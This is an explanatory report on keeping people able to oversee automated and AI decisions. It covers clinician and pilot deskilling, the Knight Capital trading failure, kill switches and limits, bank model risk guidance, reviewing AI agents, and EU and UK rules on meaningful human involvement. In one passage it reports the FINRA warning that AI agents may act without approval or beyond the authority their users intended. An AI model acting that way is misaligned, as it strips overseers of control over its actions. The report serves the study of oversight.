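The three studies give little reason to believe that experienced doctors permanently lose the ability to find polyps after months or a few years of AI use. Doctors may temporarily find fewer polyps when the AI is off, but only the Polish study found such a drop, and its mix of patients changed at the same time. None of the studies followed doctors who had trained with AI from the start, so they provide almost no evidence about never-skilling.

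### What pilots forget

Pilots have long worked with automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. They flew with different amounts of automation, navigated without the flight computer, and faced three instrument failures for which the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings.

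The 16 pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one completed the task without a significant error.

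When an instrument failed, nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was. When the altimeter gave false readings, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 followed them until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills only if they follow along while the automation works. The correlation could also mean that easily distracted pilots are worse navigators with or without automation. The study had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it shows that these skills were weak but not how much they had declined. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, researchers trained pilots to proficiency,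 stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a later study for the FAA, compared 24 airline pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight met the recent-experience rules, eight had been away from flying for six to 12 months, and eight for one to two years. The skills of collecting information, combining it and estimating appeared to fade more than planning, predicting and communicating. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight computer work was especially vulnerable. Time away from the cockpit therefore seems to have eroded the pilots' ability to use automation, but this is not evidence that automation erodes the ability to fly.

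Half of the 24 pilots struggled to program and check a holding pattern, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away. Pilots also sometimes described their own actions inaccurately, so an institution can't rely on people to report their own decline.

#### Air France 447

The crash of Air France 447 over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 began with a failure similar to the false airspeed readings in the NASA experiment. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French account, the captain left the cockpit at about 2:02. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

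The two copilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft and did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. By the time the captain returned about a minute and a half later, the aircraft had stalled. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

OHS Online's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) notes that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. People often cite the accident as a case of deskilling, but for this task it is better described as a failure to acquire the skill, and extra practice at low altitude might not have helped.

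### What aviation requires and what it recommends

US recency rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A pilot can meet this requirement while the autopilot does almost all the flying in between, so it does little to maintain the skills that faded most in the NASA study. The regulations known as Part 121 also require airlines to train pilots in set manoeuvres, including recovering from a stall, flying with unreliable airspeed, and flying departures and arrivals by hand.

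The FAA's broader guidance, *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123, 2022), states that it does not have the force of law. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow, at times for the whole departure and arrival. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard simulator exercises too well for these to measure their underlying skill. It recommends adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

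This warning fits the NASA results, in which pilots who sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures handled them no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures.

The circular advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The committee behind this advice knew of no such evidence, according to ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-9*. Regulators therefore know much more about which skills need practice than about how much practice is enough.

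European guidance is also voluntary and a little more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) asks for a careful assessment of when crews should practise on commercial flights, since passengers are on board. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* blames restrictive policies and pilots' fear that monitoring software will flag small deviations. Airlines that want pilots to practise shouldn't penalise them for flying slightly less precisely than the autopilot.

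### What unaided practice would cost patients and customers

The European Society for Organ Transplantation recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for clinicians. The simplest version is to schedule some real cases without AI, but if the AI helps, those patients lose the benefit. Let u be the share of cases a doctor does unaided for practice, and b the benefit of AI in each. Let d be the share of cases in which the AI is unavailable, and k the skill that practice preserves for them. On these grounds alone, practice is worthwhile if

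d·k > u·b

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points. If practising without AI on 5% of patients prevented the whole six-point drop they observed in Poland, the AI would have to be unavailable for more than about 6.8% of procedures, or 25 days a year, for the practice to raise overall detection. Catching the AI's mistakes when it is available would add to the benefit, but nobody has measured by how much. If the AI doesn't help experienced doctors, as in Norway, unaided practice doesn't lower detection for their patients, but the hospital also has little reason to give those doctors the AI.

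People can also practise without giving up the AI's help. A radiologist or loan officer who records her own decision before seeing the AI's practises on every case, which adds a minute or so to each. In colonoscopy, the AI could run on a screen that only a nurse can see, and the nurse could tell the doctor about anything she had missed while there was still time to check it. This would maintain the doctor's skill less reliably than working alone, because she might relax knowing that help is there.

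Periodic testing should use recorded cases with known answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's live detection rate, a hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures before and another 820 after. A set of recordings that all contain polyps would give an answer much sooner and put no patient at risk. Results achieved with AI can't replace unaided testing. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that predictions based on assisted performance overestimated how well people who had used AI would do without it.

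A bank could give each loan officer five old files a month to decide with the AI's advice removed. At half an hour each, this would take about 1.5% of her working time and would not directly affect customers. She can't question an applicant from an old file, so the bank should also have her decide some small live loans without the AI. The tests should include problems she does not expect, such as an income figure that contradicts a bank statement, because the pilots had the most trouble noticing and resolving contradictions.

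**Training before AI access** could put patients at risk. In Norway, the less experienced doctors benefited most from AI, finding a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more procedures per 100. Withholding AI from trainees could therefore harm their patients more than withholding it from senior doctors would, unless a supervisor catches what the trainees miss. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority for AI.

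A hospital could resolve this by having trainees learn on recordings first, then use AI with patients while they continue to take unaided tests. A study of competitive programming gives some support for the tests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice site where nobody enforces limits on AI. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of elite contests. This is probably because qualifying contests test the skill people have acquired, so they admit those who learn with AI and exclude those who let it do the work. A hospital that tests its trainees unaided could let those who pass keep using AI and give the others more practice before they rely on it.

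## How do financial firms limit what models may decide?

Practice and testing help people catch a bad decision, but an automated trading system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone reacts. Banks and brokers therefore also limit the damage a system can do when nobody catches its mistake. Before colleagues rely on a model, employees who did not build it look for its faults.

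### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a botched update to the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The software used no machine learning. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the failure in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

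In late July Knight installed new code on the system's eight servers, a few at a time. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a feature the firm had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. Power Peg had also become dangerous, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete and had not retested Power Peg afterward.

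When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after the customers' requests had been filled. Knight made about four million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Staff had a warning before any of this happened. Between 8:01 and the 9:30 opening, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

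When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. But the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders.

The system stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause. Trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Staff could have stopped the losses without knowing the cause by disconnecting the system, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

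The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average pace, trading would have passed $2 million within the first second, too quickly for anyone watching a screen to react. Knight knew how to build this kind of control, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

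### Trading limits, kill switches and halts

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, adopted in November 2010. The market access rule requires brokers to have controls that stop an order from reaching the market if it would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

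Most of Knight's checks came too early. They examined orders before they entered the system that failed, and nothing compared the orders going in with those coming out. One control inside the system kept prices within 9.5% of the market, but it did not apply to orders received before the opening, which included all 212 orders. A bank that wants to cap what an AI agent can pay out should therefore put the cap in the payment system, after the last piece of software that could go wrong. Instructing the agent to stay under the cap would be a much weaker control.

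A hard limit works even when nobody understands the fault. Knight's loss was about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At the same proportion, a $50 million limit would have kept the loss to about $3.5 million, plus the cost of any orders already on their way. But a limit also stops legitimate business on unusually busy days, so firms are tempted to set it too high or leave it disconnected.

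A kill switch immediately stops an automated system and leaves it in a defined safe state. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately on every trading venue. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order, which Knight's staff struggled to do.

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. If Knight had used a kill switch after ten minutes, it would still have held well over a billion dollars of unwanted positions, assuming they accumulated at the average pace. Reaching a safe state therefore also requires a plan for who will sell the positions, how quickly, and with what money. Because someone has to decide to use a kill switch, it is better as a backup to automatic limits than as a substitute for them.

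Exchanges can halt all trading at once. American stock markets pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. These halts happened four times in March 2020, and they give people time to work out what is going on. Knight's trades probably would not have triggered one. They helped to move 37 stocks by more than 10%, but Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, which can leave the overall index almost unchanged.

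### Model risk management, step by step

Trading limits suit mistakes that show up in seconds, but a faulty credit model may look fine for two years, until the loans start to go bad. Banks therefore try to find a model's faults before using it, a practice they call model risk management.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7, the standard text on model risk management for American banks for the next 15 years. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

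Suppose a bank wants to use a machine-learning model as an AI advisor on small-business loans. Under the 2026 guidance, it might proceed as follows (the figures are invented):

1. **Inventory.** The bank adds the model to a list of all those in use or development, with its owner, purpose and known weaknesses.
2. **Tiering by consequence.** It rates how much business depends on the model and what the model is for. A model behind $2 billion of lending gets a full review. For one that predicts queues at branches, it may be enough to check now and then that nobody has begun using it for something important.
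3. **Validation.** Reviewers examine the model's design and data, and compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did. This normally happens before first use. If the bank can't wait, it tells users about the gaps and restricts or closely watches the model.
4. **Effective challenge.** Experts who can force changes question the model throughout its life.
5. **Outcome monitoring.** The bank compares defaults with predictions and sets a level at which it must adjust or rebuild the model.
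6. **Limits on use.** The model advises only on loans of up to $100,000 to firms with two years of accounts. A sound model can still do harm if staff apply it to cases it was not built for.

Checking a credit model's predictions against actual defaults is slow. If the model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default and the true rate is 6%, the bank needs about 680 completed loans to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 loans a month, the bank needs more than a year to make that many loans, and it must also wait to see which borrowers default. Until then, its main protection is the limit on how much it lends on the model's advice.

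**Effective challenge** is the step that depends most on people. The agencies say that challengers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. The slightly different list in SR 11-7 was incentives, competence and influence. Either way, one missing element can make the others useless. An expert validator whose bonus depends on the lending department has a reason to approve its model, and an independent junior employee may report serious flaws that nobody acts on.

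A loan officer sees one application at a time and must decide today, while a validator can study thousands of old applications together with their outcomes. The validator might therefore discover that the model underrates every applicant with severance pay. This doesn't help the customer whose loan the officer is deciding, but it can stop the bank from repeating the mistake on similar loans.

The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, SR 26-2, although they may still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. According to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, the earlier SR 11-7 was meant to stop banks from using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models.

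SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", though banks should still decide on suitable controls for them. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, which probably includes Knight's order system. A bank that reviewed only what the agencies define as a model could therefore miss software capable of ruining it.

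#### Generative AI after SR 11-7

Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, concedes that SR 11-7 was built for an older kind of model but argues that removing it without a replacement is dangerous. The agencies planned to ask the industry for information about generative AI and agents, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

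The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following a presidential order that autumn. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives the system, and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

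According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework says that a person on the loop should have both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". A bank may record in advance when a system needs human review or suspension, and may test whether it can contain and suspend its more autonomous systems. The OCC presents all of these as steps that banks "may" take, and the framework creates no new requirements.

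State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many smaller ones, and their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when inspecting banks' AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### When loan officers overrule the credit model

Once a bank has approved a credit model, it has to decide how far its staff may depart from the score. Lenders call it a low-side override when an officer approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override when the officer rejects one who scored above it.

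Human discretion can add information that a model lacks. The Chinese loan officers described earlier earned more for their lender when they recorded such information. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment among lenders who used a machine-generated credit model. Some received a slider to adjust its recommendation, which improved their lending outcomes. The randomised result is stronger evidence that human adjustments can help, because Chen and colleagues, who studied the Chinese officers, had to estimate what the AI would have earned without them.

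Discretion can also add bias, sometimes because of how the lender measures performance. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost British lender that assigned applications to loan examiners almost at random. If the examiners were unbiased, borrowers who only just qualified should have been equally profitable across groups. Long-run profits showed bias against immigrants and older applicants, but the short-run measure the firm used to evaluate its examiners showed no sign of it. The examiners seem to have hurt both the applicants and the firm by doing what the firm rewarded.

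A bank might forbid loan officers from overriding a model, but the officers usually still enter the applicant's details. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined a bank where the score alone determined approval and officers' pay depended on lending volume. Officers entered some applications several times with different figures until the score cleared the cut-off, and loans with more attempts were more likely to default. A bank with this rule should log every attempt, because a count of overrides would be zero even if officers changed the inputs to get loans approved.

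Lenders that allow overrides have officers choose a reason code for each one and then compare results by code. Suppose 4% of loans just above the cut-off default. Officers approve 200 applicants below it because of documented income that the form cannot record, and 3% default. They approve another 100 for being long-standing customers, and 9% default. If the second group's true default rate were also 4%, nine or more defaults would occur only about 2% of the time. The bank therefore has good reason to stop accepting loyalty as a justification. It should keep the income code and add a field to the form for severance pay or irregular income.

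High-side overrides are harder to judge because a rejected applicant leaves no repayment record. The bank could approve a small random share of these cases and track whether they repay. It should also check which groups of applicants receive favourable overrides, since "long-standing customer" may serve to exclude recent immigrants. And it should ask for a document supporting each code, or officers will learn which code is always accepted.

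The OCC published examination guidance on credit scoring in 1997, but the agencies rescinded it along with SR 11-7, according to FindKnowDo. Lenders still have reasons to keep good override records. In Europe, one reason is that the EU's highest court has ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### Can a person review an AI agent?

An AI agent takes many steps on its own to complete a task, so approving each one takes a lot of staff time. If an agent prepares 2,000 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all takes 67 hours of work a day, or more than eight full-time employees. If the bank requires approval only for the largest 3%, one person can check those in two hours. For the other 97%, the bank relies on limits, sampling and the agent's tested reliability.

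The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from financial firms, at meetings with supervisors in late 2025, said their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread, because it relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around results. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the consortium, a forum of firms and outside experts, also thought that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained".

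The firms have an interest in lighter review, but their arithmetic is hard to dispute. Still, it doesn't show that outcome testing is enough by itself. Like spot checks on medical AI, such testing can miss rare failures, and Knight's software had presumably produced acceptable outcomes until the day it failed.

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 regulatory oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms decide where a person must oversee them, log what they do, and restrict what they can do. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted in November 2025 on guidelines that would also cover agents. Under these, financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it.

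MAS's deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, also led the work on AI at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally (FSB, 2026). In June, the FSB published a draft report setting out 12 sound practices. Their subjects include human oversight, explainability and performance management, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB released the finished guidance on 16 October (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026).

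The draft had a demanding definition of meaningful oversight, which Shankar quotes in a response to the consultation as requiring "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The mention of incentive is welcome because a payments clerk with the ability and authority to stop an agent may still be reluctant to do so if her manager counts approvals per hour and every stop lowers her score.

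Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are experimenting with AI that oversees other AI. This could help screen thousands of actions, but it adds little if both systems make the same mistakes.

### When many firms rely on the same model

The same difficulty arises between firms. Suppose each of ten banks uses a credit model with a 5% chance of seriously misjudging risk in a given year. If the models fail independently, the chance that three or more banks misjudge risk in the same year is about 1%. If all ten use the same model, the chance that all ten do is 5%. Each bank's own risk is 5% in both cases, so a bank can't detect the added danger of a shared model by examining only its own.

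Borrowers face a similar problem when lenders share a model. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one good applicant in 1,000 is turned away by all three. If they use the same model, all three turn away the same one in ten. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them used before.

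Supervisors have begun to examine financial firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the Bank's AI Consortium was due to report in 2026 on dependence on a small number of model providers and on whether AI could spread trouble through markets. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) explains that outside suppliers brought risks of concentration and unclear accountability in the FSB's case studies. Some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables expected switching suppliers to become harder once agents are embedded in a firm's main operations.

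Ordinary model risk management does little about the risk of many lenders relying on the same supplier's model. Under SR 26-2, a bank should consider whether its own models share data, assumptions or methods, and should validate models it buys, even though the supplier may not share the code. But a bank can't see its competitors' model inventories. A supervisor can see them and could combine them to find out how many lenders a fault in one supplier's model would affect.

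Human reviewers add little protection if they all rely on the shared model's summaries. The Bank could ask firms to test a backup model from a different supplier, or to have people keep making some lending decisions without AI. Both measures cost money and mostly benefit others, so firms are unlikely to do enough of either voluntarily.

### Does validation become paperwork?

The main criticism of these reviews is that they can generate paperwork without making firms safer. Before the market access rule took effect, for example, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Later reviews had the same gap, and employees disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed.

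Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not check whether its other systems could send bad orders. The annual certification that the chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, because of a drafting error that nobody noticed.

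American regulators partly accept the criticism. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that in August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued standards meant to shift examiners' attention from process and documentation to material financial risks. In a related complaint, Shankar argues that the FSB's draft lets a firm assert that its governance worked without having to show that it operated when a particular decision was made.

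Less paperwork would not have saved Knight, though. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the event. Unlike the compliance staff's list of controls, which didn't require anyone to check anything, that procedure would have required a second technician to check the eighth server. Examiners who stop reading documents altogether would miss useful procedures like this one along with the lists that prompt no checks.

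There is also evidence that independent review works when the reviewer can refuse approval. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied a German bank that required a risk manager's approval only for mortgage applicants rated worse than a set threshold. It compared loans on either side of the threshold and found that the risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half. An effect that large is hard to explain if the reviews were a formality. However, the risk managers were reviewing loans, not models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

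A bank can check whether its own validators have this kind of influence by counting the models they have rejected, restricted or forced developers to change. If they have approved 60 models in a row without a single change, they probably lack expertise or standing, although the developers may just be very good. The bank can also test its controls directly instead of relying on documents. It can send absurd orders through a copy of its trading system to see whether the limits block them, or give its validators a model with a planted flaw to see whether they find it.

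## What do laws on human oversight require, and do they work?

American bank regulators mostly recommend checks on models. Other lawmakers go further and require organisations to involve a person in decisions, or to give those affected extra rights when nobody was meaningfully involved. The EU's AI Act sets out how companies must build and staff high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Rights under data protection laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), depend on who made the decision, so a court may have to work out whether the loan officer who signed a refusal actually made it.

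### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, screens job applicants, or serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

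Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. The table goes through its clauses, with invented examples from lending.

| Clause | What the provider must make possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | The officer sees each recommendation before the bank acts on it |
| 14(2) | Oversight prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Staff can notice that the model rejects everyone on severance pay |
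| 14(3) | Oversight matches the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, through built-in features or steps for the user | The manual tells the bank to have two people review large loans |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, and can detect malfunctions | A notice that the model has seen few gig workers |
| 14(4)(b) | They remain aware of automation bias | A prompt to read the file before the score |
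| 14(4)(c) | They interpret the output correctly | A scale showing how often borrowers with this score default |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | A manual application form |
| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A control that pauses the model and sends new files to staff |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities | None in lending |

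The abilities listed in Article 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have some room to decide how far to go.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

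The Financial Stability Board's draft definition of meaningful oversight included incentives, but Article 26 does not mention them. Courts would have to decide whether the word "support" in Article 26 rules out paying officers by the number of files they close.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

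#### Can a law make people aware of a bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and awareness may not help much. In one study, physicians in Pakistan remained vulnerable to bad AI advice even after training.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the clause on automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act should require providers to take measures that reduce the bias, because the article requires oversight to be effective. Providers could read the clause as requiring only a warning in the manual, which Laux and Ruschemeier reject. Their reading is more sensible, but no court has had to choose between the two.

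The law also places the duty on the provider, which has less control over the problem than the bank deploying the system. The provider designs the screen, but the bank sets the workload, and a better prompt can't make up for too little time. Laux and Ruschemeier think Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act could plausibly be read together, so that deployers would also have to act on the causes they control.

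A regulator would then have to prove that automation bias had occurred. One bad approval would rarely prove this, because an officer who checked everything could have made the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the system's logs for signs such as implausibly short gaps between decisions.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the test. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and a manager who accepts the list may reasonably think that such a small gap proves nothing. The provider's threshold doesn't bind the manager, since EU discrimination law relies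 more on context than on a fixed ratio.

Providers can also classify some systems as not high-risk, for example if a system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give such a system influence even if its provider didn't intend it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so most consumer credit scoring could not use it.

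### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

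Under European guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Otherwise, a bank might claim that its refusals were not "solely" automated because someone clicked "confirm" on each one.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, since the agency would not have to explain its score and the bank might be unable to.

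In Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if a bank officer has real power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules, with trained and authorised staff, and still be using an automated decision under the GDPR.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. That is good evidence that the score influenced decisions, but not proof. To show that its officers make the decisions, a bank will need records of what they examined and concluded before they saw the score.

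#### What the applicant can find out

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, the agency must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much she can see.

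Explanations often fail to help reviewers catch errors, but they can help applicants spot mistakes in the data about themselves. The German customer on severance pay could not have judged whether the bank's rating model was sound. If the bank had told him that it had recorded his income as zero, he could have seen the mistake at once.

### What counts as meaningful involvement?

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions towards permission with safeguards. A company can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people, lets them respond and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

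Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The data protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for involvement to be meaningful:

- A person reviews the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome.
- They are able to influence the outcome.
- They have the discretion and authority to change the decision.
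- They have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- They take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The review must happen in every case, before the decision takes effect. The ICO states that spot checks are not enough, because they would leave decisions about some people unchecked. It also says that designing the system doesn't count as review, because nobody can assess applicants before they apply. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

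California's privacy rules, adopted in 2025, use a shorter test. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a business makes a significant decision without such a reviewer, it must notify people in advance and explain the decision on request. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, for example because it offers an appeal to a qualified person. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial and health privacy laws already cover, which limits the rules' effect on banks and health insurers.

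A loan officer who opens each file that the system marks red, looks at the score for three seconds and clicks "refuse" fails both tests, because she has not considered the evidence. If she read every file for ten minutes but always adopted the system's view, she could pass both. Neither test measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, so a company can satisfy them with people who have authority, training and time but perform no better than the radiologists in Dratsch's study did when given wrong suggestions.

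The ICO's position on spot checks also shows that a legal right can conflict with accuracy. A lender might catch more faults by reviewing 3% of refusals thoroughly than by rushing through all of them. But the other 97% would legally be automated decisions, so a lender that reviewed only the sample would have to give those applicants the safeguards.

#### Parliament's criticism

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger rules. In September 2026 it concluded that having a human in the loop is not enough to make human involvement meaningful. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee's standard is that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

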